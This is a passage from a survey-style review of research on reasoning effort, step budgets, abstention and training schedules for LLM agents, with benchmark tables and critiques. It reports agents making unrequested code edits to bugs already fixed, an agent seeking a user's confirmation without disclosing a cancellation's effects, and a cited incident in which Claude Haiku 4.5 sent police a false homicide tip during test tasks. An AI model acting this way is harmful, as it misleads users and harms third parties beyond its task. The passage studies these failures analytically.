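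|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, then low | 59.6% | $1.69 | 43.8% | $3.81 |
| Low, then xhigh | 76.8% | $3.80 | 59.0% | $10.99 |
| Xhigh, then xhigh | 79.9% | $6.04 | 64.2% | $17.61 |

Two attempts at xhigh solved the most tasks, so part of laddering's advantage over a single xhigh run comes from the second attempt. Laddering still costs much less than two xhigh attempts. For GPT-5.6-sol, making the first attempt at xhigh instead of low effort raised the share of tasks solved by 3.1 percentage points and cost $2.24 more per task.

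All these calculations use the benchmark's verdict to check the first attempt. A real user may have only an incomplete test suite, or no check at all. If the check accepts a wrong result, the process stops there, and if it rejects a correct one, the agent makes an unnecessary run at top effort. The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a check, as the Terminal-Bench example shows. The user must also be able to undo the first attempt.

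Without a check, the model could instead choose its effort from the task description. Sun and colleagues also tested this and found no consistent advantage over choosing levels at random. Later methods choose effort step by step, so they can also use what the agent has already observed.

Laddering looks better when the user's time counts as a cost. When Sun and colleagues valued waiting at $33.54 an hour, the average US wage, the saving for GPT-5.6-terra on Terminal-Bench rose from 4.8% to 19.5%. The higher figure assumes that the user does nothing else while the agent generates text, so it overstates the cost of waiting for anyone who can work on something else.

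### Why studies of effort disagree

Earlier studies seem to contradict each other about whether reasoning effort helps at all. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) compared effort levels on nine agent benchmarks. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested agents on 382 professional tasks, such as hospital triage and delivery routing, in environments simulated by a language model. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen et al., 2026) had agents build 101 financial models and scored the workbooks for accuracy and quality. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai et al., 2026) studied agents that reverse-engineer compiled programs to find a hidden string.

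| Study | Models and effort levels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and colleagues | Three Claude models, none and high; o4-mini, low and high | No gain in 21 of 36 comparisons |
| Hu and colleagues | GPT-5.2, none and xhigh | 54.7% → 82.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6, low and max | 70.2% → 73.8% |
| Poeltl and colleagues | Claude Fable 5.1, low, high and max | 86.9 → 88.3 → 90.1 out of 100 |
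| Benkraouda and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7, low, high and extra-high | 51.7% → 48.3% → 44.8% |

According to the 2025 paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count of 21 out of 36 (58%) includes ties. Even if effort made no difference, ties would push the share of "equal or lower" results above half. The comparison therefore shows no general benefit from higher effort, but it is poor evidence of harm. The "high" setting also gave the Claude models only 4,096 reasoning tokens, and all the models tested are now old.

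The two models' gains on OccuBench probably differ largely because GPT-5.2 started with no reasoning and Opus 4.6 with a low level. In the main results, which used high effort, GPT-5.2 completed 79.6% of the tasks. About 25 points of its gain therefore came between none and high, and only 2.6 between high and xhigh. Opus 4.6 gained a similar 2.3 points from high to its maximum. As on WebArena, the first reasoning tokens seem to help more than later ones.

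The simulation may also have made reasoning more useful. Hu and colleagues note that their simulator models the logic of a profession rather than its real data. A language model generates plausible observations, which an agent may be able to anticipate from general knowledge more easily than the contents of a real database. Many of the tasks also state the rule that decides the outcome. In one, a delivery vehicle had to keep its battery above 15% at all times. Claude Opus 4.6 saw a charge of 28%, reasoned that the trip might break the limit and recharged first. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same information but didn't reason this through, and it drove off and arrived with 12.5%.

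Completion rates also depend heavily on which model simulates the environment. When GPT-5.2 replaced Gemini 3 Flash as the simulator, it invented rooms and rules, and the average completion rate of eight agents fell from 67.9% to 29.3%. The benefit of effort could also depend on the simulator. But simulation can't fully explain GPT-5.2's large gain from higher effort, because GPT-5.6-luna improved from 39.3% with no reasoning to 70.8% at xhigh on Terminal-Bench, where the agent works in a real command line.

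An agent that already does well at low effort has little to gain from higher effort. Opus 5 got full marks at every effort level in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, which warns that this doesn't show that effort is useless. On the spreadsheets, Fable 5.1 gained only 3.2 points, but that is about a quarter of the 13.1 points it missed at low effort. Scores on this task also run high, since returning the starting workbook unchanged earns about 50. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) found a much larger effect where low effort usually failed. In its harder condition, higher effort raised the share of episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 10% to 90%. The tokens used per solved task hardly changed, because the low-effort agent used so many on failed episodes.

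When an agent's budget is limited, extra reasoning can hurt its performance. In *Reveree*, 85% of Opus's failures came when the agent ran out of budget, so longer reasoning may have left it with less for analyzing the program. Benkraouda and colleagues think the agents lacked competence more than resources, since a larger budget let them solve only four of 28 such challenges (14%). But Opus's whole decline was only two or four challenges, since its three success rates match 15, 14 and 13 solved out of 29, or twice those numbers out of 58. Either the budget or chance could explain all of it. The two OpenAI models in the same test did worse at medium effort but best at the highest level.

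*CLASHarness* (2026) shows the effect of a step limit more clearly. It allowed agents 20 steps on computer-use tasks and compared low with high effort in ten models. At high effort, five improved and four stayed about the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 13.5% to 3.0% because it got into repetitive loops and hit the step limit in 92% of its failed runs. Models that used more reasoning tokens per run tended to succeed less often, although raising a given model's effort usually helped or made no difference. Choosing the effort setting from a comparison between models would therefore have been a mistake.

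In real-time tasks, the environment keeps changing while the agent thinks. *LOLPlay* (2026) tested three models as agents in the video game League of Legends. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, and its response time more than doubled from low to high. A difference of three tasks is small, but none of the three models completed more tasks at high effort than at low.

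Higher effort sometimes fails to improve results, probably because the data are the limit. In *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Codex and Claude Code to model how people had behaved in a word game. Across 140 valid runs, the agents used two to three times as many tokens and wrote longer programs at higher effort, but effort had no statistically significant effect on any of the four target measures after correction for multiple tests. Human players may be hard to predict from 28 recorded games, and the agent can't get more games by reasoning longer or running its own code more often.

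The effect of higher effort may also depend on the scaffold. On navigation tasks in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), raising GPT-5.6 from default to xhigh effort increased its success rate from 56% to 62% in Codex but lowered it from 60% to 55% in a simpler scaffold. Each figure comes from a single run of 100 episodes, so these changes could be noise. Claude Fable 5's success rate rose more, from 68.3% to 78%, and all four Claude models in the study did at least slightly better at maximum effort.

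## When agents act too much or stop at the wrong time

Raising the effort level also does little to stop an agent from acting when it should do nothing. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) asked agents to deal with bugs that no longer existed, and the agents often changed the code anyway. Web-search agents have had the opposite problem, giving up with most of their allowed searches unused. Both kinds of agent misjudge whether another action is worth taking. Most remedies researchers have tried give the agent missing information about its task or budget.

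### Bugs that no longer exist

Software projects receive many bug reports about problems that someone has already reported or fixed. A 2013 study that Gloaguen and colleagues cite found that duplicates can make up 49% of all bug reports. An agent that handles such reports without supervision should sometimes leave the code unchanged.

To test this, they took 200 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified, applied the human-written fix to each repository and gave the agent the original issue. An agent abstained correctly if it changed no executable code, though it could add tests, comments or documentation. In the easier version, the fix was the latest commit and the agent could run the project's tests immediately. Even so, the five models made needless edits in 35% to 65% of cases.

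The wording of the prompt had a large effect. The table shows how often two of the models correctly abstained, with error bars of about 4 to 7 points either way.

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| The issue text alone | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| Edit the code to address the issue | 56.5% | 36.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5% | 47.5% |
| Reproduce the issue, and make no changes if it is gone | 80.5% | 88.5% |

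The third prompt still includes an instruction to fix the bug, so an agent that edits code after failing to reproduce the bug is partly following instructions. Only the fourth prompt allows the agent to do nothing. This permission didn't make the agents worse at fixing real bugs. On the original tasks, where the bugs were still present, Sonnet solved 72.5% with the permission and 72.0% without it, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 65.5% with it and 60.8% without it.

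More reasoning helped much less than permission to abstain. With the issue text alone, GPT-5.4 mini's correct abstention rose from 61.5% at low effort to 65.8% at the highest level, a difference well within the error bars. The main experiment also used the highest level and got 60.5%, so the result varied more between two runs at that level than across all four effort levels.

GPT-5.4 was used to label the actions in Sonnet's trajectories and compare what the agents had done. On 50 trajectories that humans also labeled, 80.5% of its labels matched theirs, and it found 75% of the human labels. The published percentages imply that Sonnet made needless edits in 70 of its 200 runs with the issue text alone. In 52 of these, it never recognized that the bug was gone, and in the other 18 it recognized this but edited anyway. Agents that abstained were about twice as likely to have checked the repository's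 history, and they more often tried to reproduce the bug before editing.

Many needless edits therefore resemble overthinking as Cuadron and colleagues define it, since the agent trusted the bug report instead of checking available evidence. But checking didn't always prevent needless edits. When the prompt asked Sonnet to reproduce the issue and then fix it, the agent recognized that the bug was gone in 79.5% of runs but abstained from editing in only 65.5%. When the prompt allowed it to make no changes, it recognized that the bug was gone in 81.0% of runs and abstained in 80.5%.

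The benchmark counts any change to executable code as a failure. According to the labels, in 87% of the runs with needless edits, the agent repaired a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of those repairs may have been useful.

Permission to abstain can also make agents leave faulty code unedited. In a second test on 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues first applied a faulty patch by a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, so the code still needed work. With the issue text alone, Sonnet edited the code in 29.3% of these tasks and solved 8.7%, although it solved 27.3% of the same tasks when it started from the original code. With permission to abstain, Sonnet edited the code in only 18.7% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini did so in 6.4%.

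Both models edited the half-repaired code less often than they edited code that was already correct, so the paper's term "action bias" describes only part of the problem. The agents have trouble telling correct code from incorrect code, and the prompt makes them more or less likely to edit either kind. Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that the tendency to edit comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that mostly require a change. They didn't train a model to test this, but it is plausible because training that never rewards an empty patch wouldn't teach an agent when to submit one.

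### Search agents that don't use their budget

*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that answer hard questions with two tools, one for searching the web and one for opening pages. The study set a separate limit on the use of each tool. The table gives the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require persistent searching.

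| Limit per tool | Budget tracker | Accuracy | Searches | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ |
| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ |

Raising the search limit from 30 to 100 added less than half a search per question on average, since only 0.8% of runs reached 50 searches. Most runs stopped because the agent judged that it had an answer or had got stuck, and the agent had no information about its remaining budget.

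After each tool result, the budget tracker adds a short note with the number of searches and page visits used and remaining. The first prompt also contains advice for each budget level. With at least 70% of the budget left, the agent should send three to five varied queries at once and open two or three promising pages. With 10% to 30% left, it should send one narrow query and open at most one page. Because the tracker adds the count and the advice together, the experiments don't show which of them helped.

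At a limit of 100, the tracker gave small but consistent accuracy gains of 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points across three models and three sets of questions. As the table shows, an agent with the tracker and a limit of 10 matched the accuracy of one with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost.

The effect was much larger for software agents, which tended to run out of commands. On SWE-bench Verified with a limit of 50 commands, Gemini 3 Flash used 46 on average and solved 36.8% of the tasks. Here a higher limit did help without a tracker, and the agent solved 63.0% with a limit of 70. Adding the tracker at the 50-command limit raised the solve rate from 36.8% to 55.4% with almost the same number of commands. The tracker probably helped because it showed the agent when the limit was near, so the agent could finish its patch before the scaffold cut it off. A tracker can therefore help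 both agents that stop too early and agents that would run out of steps.

### Putting tokens and tool calls on one scale

Liu and colleagues measure the cost of a question as

C = c_token + Σ cᵢPᵢ

where c_token is the price of all the tokens, including the lower rate for cached input, cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. They set the price of every search or page visit at a tenth of a cent. For the agent with a limit of 100 and no tracker, the 15.6 calls cost about 1.6 cents and the tokens about 8.3 cents.

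The result depends heavily on the price of the tool. OpenAI and Anthropic charge one cent per search, and at that price the agent's 14.2 searches would cost more than all its tokens. Whether an agent saves money by searching instead of thinking could therefore depend on the provider.

### Planning and checking with the budget in view

Liu and colleagues built a method called BATS (Budget Aware Test-time Scaling) around the tracker. The agent first sorts the clues in a question into broad ones, such as a person's profession, that can produce candidates, and narrow ones that can confirm a candidate. It starts with the broad clues because a search for an obscure detail can use up the budget without finding anyone. It also keeps a branching checklist of its plan, including failed steps and how much of the budget each one used, so that it doesn't repeat them.

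When the agent proposes an answer, it uses a separate prompt to check the answer against every clue and mark each clue as satisfied, contradicted or not yet verifiable. If all are satisfied, the answer passes. If a few are not yet verifiable and enough budget remains, the agent continues on the same path. Otherwise it starts a new path, keeping only a summary of what it learned. After an answer passes, the agent keeps making new attempts until the budget for one of its tools runs out. A model then chooses among the answers that passed.

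With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS answered 24.6% of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the plain agent. But it cost about $1.10 per question, 11 times as much as the plain agent. A fairer comparison lets the plain agent start new runs until it has used the same budget and then takes a majority vote. On 200 BrowseComp questions, BATS was more accurate than voting at every budget level. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, a form of BATS that stopped at the first answer to pass reached 37% accuracy for about 23 cents per question, while voting cost more than 50 cents per question to reach the same accuracy.

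With early stopping, BATS scored 18.7% on BrowseComp, but only 17.0% without the planning and 15.4% without the check. Accuracy rose to 24.6% when the agent continued after an answer passed the check, so the check had almost certainly passed a fair number of wrong answers.

These 2025 models had few tokens for reasoning (1,024 for Gemini 2.5 Pro) and no special training for the task. OpenAI's Deep Research, which had such training, scored 51.5% on BrowseComp that year. Newer search agents may use a large budget without being told about it, but training with a long horizon can also make agents explore aimlessly.

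### Exploring or committing

A tracker shows how much budget remains, but the agent also needs to know how likely its current answer is to be right. Calibrate-Then-Act, a method by Ding and colleagues, supplies this information as a prior, meaning the agent's probabilities before it has looked at anything. The method treats each task as a series of choices between exploring, which reveals something about a hidden fact, and committing to an answer, which ends the task. A correct answer earns 1, multiplied by a discount factor for each exploratory action, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This is the value of information again, except that exploring scales the reward down instead of subtracting from it.

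Their simplest task is a version of Pandora's Box, a search problem from economics. One of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can check a box, which multiplies the final reward by γ, or guess, which ends the task. Suppose the probabilities for boxes A, B and C are 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28. If γ is 0.2, guessing B immediately has an expected reward of 0.68. Checking B first and guessing C if B is empty finds the prize 96% of the time, but its expected reward is 0.2 × 0.96, or 0.19. If γ is 0.8, the same plan has an expected reward of 0.77, so the agent should check B first.

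Ding and colleagues state that the best policy is to guess if some box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely one. Guessing is right when a box is above γ, since a plan that begins with a check can never be worth more than γ. Checking is right in the remaining cases with two boxes, but not always with three. If three boxes are equally likely and γ is 0.4, no box is above γ, so an agent following the rule would check first. That is worth only 0.27, while guessing at once is worth 0.33.

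They tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 100 three-box problems. Given the prior, its choices matched their policy 94% of the time with reasoning and only 20% without it. On the example with γ at 0.2, the model without reasoning checked A, the least likely box, then B, and finally guessed C for a reward of at most 0.04. Here a short calculation before acting prevented useless actions. With reasoning but no prior, the match rate was 23%, but that comparison means little because an agent can't be expected to find the best box without knowing the probabilities.

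On the question-answering task, the agent could answer from memory or first retrieve a document. It should retrieve when

γ · p_ret ≥ p_direct

where p_ret is its chance of answering correctly with a document and p_direct its chance without one. If p_ret is 0.58 and γ is 0.5, retrieving is worth 0.29, so the agent should answer from memory whenever its own chance is higher than that. To estimate p_direct, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was and corrected the reply with a regression fitted to other questions. The correction cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.618 to 0.029.

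| Agent | Retrieves | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retrieves | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| No reasoning, no prior | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Reasoning, no prior | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Reasoning and prior | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Reasoning added more to the reward than the prior did. Both gains depend on a severe penalty, which removed between 35% and 90% of the reward for a single retrieval. If the penalty matched the price of a real web search, an agent that almost always retrieves might well be the best in the table.

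### Why reinforcement learning settled on testing first

The file-reading task is closer to programming. The agent must load a data file without knowing its column separator, its quotation mark or how many header rows to skip. It can test one of these features at a time or guess all three and run its code. The filename contains hints, such as "_eu" or "_tab", which a tiny classifier trained on other files turns into probabilities. The classifier's best guess for each feature is right about 67% of the time, close to the highest accuracy possible from the filenames alone.

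Whether an agent should guess or test first depends on how much reward it could lose either way. Suppose each guess is independently right 67% of the time and each test multiplies the reward by 0.8. The table gives the expected reward of two plans.

| Each run of the code multiplies the reward by | Test all three features, then run | Guess and run, then test and rerun if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.56 |
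| 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

An agent should therefore guess first when the penalty for running code is low and test first when it is high. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B always tested first, regardless of the penalty. With the classifier's probabilities in its prompt, it adapted to the penalty, even before any training. Training with the probabilities gave an average reward of 0.268, versus 0.259 without them. The advantage was statistically significant at the two settings where the penalty for running code was relatively low, and absent at the other two.

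Ding and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without the prior failed to learn the structure of the data. The way such training works suggests two possible reasons. First, credit assignment is difficult because the reward doesn't show whether the filename had made the format predictable, whereas the classifier learns from the correct value of each feature. Second, the untrained agent tested first every time, and if it rarely guesses first during training, it gets little evidence that guessing can raise the reward. Adding the prior to the prompt makes the agent guess in some rollouts, so training can compare guessing with testing.

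A similar problem would probably arise on the question-answering task. Ding and colleagues expect that a model trained on it for a long time would memorize facts instead of learning how much to trust its memory, but they didn't test this.

The method also needs a good prior. Corrupting the classifier's output until its accuracy fell to 52% reduced the average reward to 0.251, the same as with no information about the format and lower than with ordinary reinforcement learning. With confident but mostly wrong probabilities, the reward fell to 0.203. According to the appendix, the decline is gradual, but an operator would gain nothing from a prior that is only 52% accurate.

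### What the agent leaves unsaid

When an agent works for a person, the person's replies are also observations, and their usefulness depends on what the agent has told the person. If a customer agrees to a cancellation without knowing its effects, their answer is misleading.

Li, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Is Not Telling*, tested whether private reasoning helps in such conversations. Before every step, agents had to use a "think" tool, which adds a note to their context that the user can't see. An effort setting, by contrast, changes the model's own reasoning. The researchers tested five models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, on retail, airline and phone tasks, with a language model playing the user.

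Forced thinking lowered the success rate in 10 of the 15 model-task combinations and raised it in the other five. With GPT-4.1, it cut success on retail tasks from 73.3% to 65.5% but raised it on airline tasks from 44.0% to 52.0%. Asking for more thought didn't reliably make the agent tell the user more, and in several settings its messages became shorter.

In one retail task, the user wanted to cancel a garden hose from a larger order. Without the tool, the agent explained that it could cancel only the whole order, and the user decided not to cancel. With the tool, the agent asked the user to confirm the cancellation without mentioning this limit, and the user agreed. The published excerpt of the agent's private note doesn't mention the limit either, so the agent may have overlooked it rather than withheld it.

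An experiment on 214 failed runs supports this reading. For each failed run, there was another in which the agent succeeded on the same task without the tool. Li and colleagues rewrote the last message before the agent first changed the database in each failed run, then let the conversation continue from there.

| Added to the agent's message | First change corrected | Task eventually succeeded |
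|---|---|---|
| More words, no new facts | 6.1% | 19.0% |
| Content of the agent's private note | 6.5% | 15.4% |
| Facts from the successful run | 11.7% | 20.3% |

Showing the user the private note was hardly better than padding the message, so the notes probably didn't contain what the user needed. The missing facts were most often corrections to the user's mistaken beliefs or rules that limited what the user could do. Supplying these facts made the agent's next change correct more often but barely affected the final outcome. Poor disclosure therefore explains some of these failures, but apparently not most.

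A prompt that told agents to disclose relevant facts before asking for a decision raised the success rate of GPT-4o with forced thinking from 52.3% to 57.6%, and that of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 59.2% to 62.6%. This reversed most of the harm from forced thinking, but both models still did worse than the 57.8% and 64.7% they had scored without the think tool or the new prompt.

### Simulating an action before taking it

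An agent's mistake can do more harm than losing a customer's order, and that harm can far outweigh the tokens the action used. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) covers an October 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while performing test tasks on real webpages.

An agent can avoid some of this risk by predicting what an action would do. Best-of-n could then work on systems that an operator can't copy, such as a company's live database. If several attempts ran there at once and one deleted a record, the others would find it missing. Using a model to predict each result lets the attempts proceed without touching the data, but the model can't predict well without information about what the database contains.

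In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-Time Scaling Without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (October 2026) proposed letting the simulator inspect the live system. For each action the main agent considers, the simulator, itself an agent, queries the system through read-only tools for at most six steps, then predicts the observation that the action would produce. If the result follows mechanically, as when an action replaces a word throughout a document, the simulator computes it with a short program instead of writing it out. Only the predicted observation goes back to the main agent. After several simulated attempts, the model picks the most promising one to carry out for real.

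This division of work between reading and reasoning fits the information argument. An agent that simulated cancelling the garden hose this way could read the order and the store's rules and learn that the other items would be cancelled too.

The simulator chooses each query after seeing the last result, which can save a great deal of reading. A customer's record may name an account, the account a policy, and the policy an exception that decides the outcome. With K possibilities at each of D lookups, a simulator that follows the chain needs at most D + 1 reads. One that must choose all its reads in advance needs at least

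(1 − δ − 1/β) · K^D

where δ is the acceptable error rate and β the number of bits in the fact it needs. With ten possibilities at each of three lookups, an error rate of 10% and a ten-bit fact, that means 4 reads against 800.

The table compares this simulator with one that predicts the result in a single call from a description of the environment. With each simulator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose among 16 simulated attempts, and the figures show how often the chosen attempt succeeded in the real environment.

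| Tasks | Single-call simulator | Simulator that reads the system |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline service | 60.0% | 86.0% |
| τ-bench, retail service | 19.3% | 89.5% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 8.5% | 63.6% |
| OfficeBench, three applications | 16.1% | 23.2% |

The gain averaged 40 percentage points across three models and all the tasks, but much of this reflects a weak baseline. With one simulated attempt, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the single-call simulator solved 9.7% of the retail tasks, whereas GPT-4o, a far older model, solved 64% by acting directly in *Thinking Is Not Telling*. The comparison with a simulator trained to predict environments is more informative. The reading simulator beat it by 12 points on average, with both built on the same Qwen model.

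On 64 office tasks, the method used no more tokens than the other simulators even though it read before every simulated action, mainly because each prediction ran in its own short context. Without separate contexts, it used about nine times as many tokens.

Read-only access is a limited safeguard. Someone has to decide which queries are harmless, and Li and colleagues assume that the system stays the same while the simulator reads it, but in a shared workspace someone else may change a record between the simulation and the real action. Reading a database also can't show how a person will respond to an email, so for such actions the agent still has to rely on its own prediction or ask someone first.

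## Training agents with a growing number of steps

Budget trackers and simulators help an agent after training, but how long it tends to search depends largely on the trajectories it learned from. After their prompting experiments on WebArena, Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B to take more steps when a task needs them. Setting a high step limit from the start of training worked badly. Their method, TTI (Test-Time Interaction), starts with a low limit and raises it as training proceeds.

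### Learning from successful attempts

TTI builds on filtered behavior cloning, one of the simplest forms of reinforcement learning. Each iteration runs as follows:

1. The agent attempts 512 tasks and may take at most h steps on each.
2. An evaluator labels every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. The training program samples 512 successful trajectories from its store, favoring recent ones.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in those trajectories more probable.

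For each successful trajectory, the last stage increases

Σ log π(aₜ | cₜ)

where the sum runs over the steps. This is the usual reinforcement learning update with an advantage of 1 for every success and 0 for every failure, so failed attempts have no effect on the weights. Shen and colleagues chose the method because it stays stable during training, but it copies everything in a successful trajectory, including the detours. A success that took 18 steps also contributes three times as many actions to the update as one that took six, even if 12 of the 18 were useless.

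### Fixed limits of 5 and 20 steps

Shen and colleagues first trained separate agents with fixed limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps, using the 750 WebArena tasks outside their test set. At test time, every agent could take up to 30 steps.

The agent trained with a limit of five steps learned fastest, then got worse as training continued. It often ended a task too early, although it had plenty of steps left. Most WebArena tasks take about six steps, so a limit of five excludes many successes, and the agent sees examples of finishing quickly but none of a long search. It also has less data to learn from, because fewer trajectories succeed and each is short. A lower learning rate can reduce the decline but doesn't supply the missing examples.

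With a limit of 20 steps, learning was slow. Shen and colleagues read the trajectories and found that the agent at first associated going back and trying random links with success. This is the credit assignment problem again, and the agent needed several iterations to recover.

The best limit also depended on the website. Higher limits helped in the shop's content management system, where tasks require exploration, but made little difference on the discussion forum.

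### Raising the limit in stages

TTI sets the limit for iteration i in one of two ways:

hᵢ = min(h_min + i, h_max) (additive)

hᵢ = min(h_min × i, h_max) (multiplicative)

Shen and colleagues compared the two schedules with a minimum of 10 steps and a maximum of 30. The additive run started at 10 steps instead of the 11 that the formula gives, so it was one step below the formula's value throughout. The table also includes the schedule from their larger experiments, which stayed at 20 steps for an extra iteration.

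| Iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, by the formula | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 20 |
| Additive, as run | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 19 |
| Multiplicative | 10 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Larger experiments | 10 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |

After ten iterations, the agent solved 32.25% of the test tasks with the multiplicative schedule and 29.50% with the additive one, a difference of less than two of the 62 tasks. Shen and colleagues suggest that early exposure to long trajectories keeps the agent from settling into shortcuts. But the step limit averaged 27 under the multiplicative schedule and 14.5 under the additive one, which would have needed 21 iterations to reach 30. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the multiplicative pattern is better or whether the additive agent simply needed longer trajectories.

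### Results on WebVoyager and WebArena

For the larger experiments, Shen and colleagues had Gemma explore websites and propose its own tasks, which produced 128,000 tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark on 13 real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. Twelve iterations of 512 attempts would have used only about 6,100 of the WebVoyager tasks, so the size of the collection is a poor measure of how much training the agent got. A larger Gemma model labeled the attempts, and its labels agreed with WebArena's checkers 88.9% of the time, so some of the "successes" that the agent learned from were probably failures.

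| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed limit of 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed limit of 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
| TTI, from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

These scores belong to a small model from early 2025, and the best agents already scored much higher. OpenAI's computer-using agent scored 87.0% on WebVoyager and 58.1% on WebArena that year.

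On WebVoyager, training with a fixed limit of 30 steps left the agent 10.6 points worse than no training, which is strong evidence against that limit. But in the smaller experiment, the agent with a limit of 20 recovered after several iterations, so the agent with a limit of 30 might also have recovered if it had trained for more than 12 iterations.

TTI's advantage over a fixed limit of 10 steps is less certain. It solves about 24 more tasks on WebVoyager and 19 more on WebArena, or roughly 1.7 and 1.1 standard errors if the scores are independent. Shen and colleagues report one score per method, so these standard errors don't include variation between training runs. TTI scores higher on both benchmarks, but neither result would be convincing alone.

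The effect of TTI also varied widely between websites, each of which has only about 33 tasks. On Allrecipes, TTI raised the success rate from 25.7% to 57.1%. On GitHub, TTI lowered the rate from 54.8% to 45.2%, while the agent with a fixed limit of 10 steps reached 70.9%. Shen and colleagues think Gemma already knew GitHub well and needed little exploration there. The TTI agent sometimes ignored the site's own filters and searched the web instead, which brought in distracting information.

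### Longer trajectories with less thought per step

The TTI agent's trajectories got shorter at first, then longer once the step limit reached 30. At that point the agent also went back to earlier pages and opened the Bing search page more often. One task was to find an apple pie recipe with at least four stars and more than 50 reviews, then report the baking temperature. Early in training, the agent kept retrying the first recipe it had found. The fully trained agent tried one recipe with a pop-up it couldn't close and another that gave no temperature, then returned to the list and found one that met all the conditions.

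As its trajectories grew longer, the agent generated fewer reasoning tokens before each action, although the reward didn't depend on how many it generated. Shen and colleagues conclude that it learned to trade per-step reasoning for interaction. But tokens per action also fell slightly in their experiment with fixed limits, so the effect doesn't require a growing limit. Filtered behavior cloning might be enough to cause it. If successful trajectories happen to contain shorter thoughts, the update makes short thoughts more probable whether or not they contributed to the success.

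Some failures suggest that the agent would have benefited from more thought. When asked for a GitHub project created in 2022, it found one from 2021, noted that the date didn't meet the requirement, and submitted it anyway. The agent already had the date in its context, so it didn't need another observation. Shen and colleagues think longer reasoning at each step could reduce such errors.

Another common failure was that the agent returned to the Bing search page when an action didn't work, instead of trying another menu or filter on the same website. It sometimes did this several times in one trajectory. These resets use up steps, so the length of a trajectory overstates how much the agent explored.

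Prompting the agent for a final check, as in the earlier experiments, still improved every TTI checkpoint that Shen and colleagues tested, but it helped less as training went on and the agent began to check more on its own.

### Other tests of horizon schedules

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentGym-RL*, also raised the limit at regular intervals during training. On search questions, an agent with a fixed limit of 10 steps learned faster at first and then collapsed, while one with a fixed limit of 5 improved steadily and then plateaued. In Shen and colleagues' WebArena runs, by contrast, the short limit gave the fast start and the later decline. The tasks and training methods differ, so there is no general rule for recognizing a bad limit from the learning curve. In both studies, though, neither a short nor a long fixed limit worked well.

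Xi and colleagues found that the staged limit raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 34.00% to 38.25% on search questions and from 22.00% to 26.00% on WebArena. The WebArena scores are consistent with a test of 50 tasks, so the gain there would be two tasks. The 22.00% comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 16.00% for the same agent.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Elastic Horizon*. They trained two Qwen2.5 models with fixed limits and with both kinds of schedule, all using the same reinforcement learning algorithm, which also learns from failures. The benchmarks were AppWorld, where an agent operates nine simulated apps through their programming interfaces, and the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The table gives the average success rate over eight attempts per task. The last row shows results for their own method, which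 adjusts the limit automatically.

| Step limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| TTI-style: 15, 20, 30, 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear, from 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| Automatic | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

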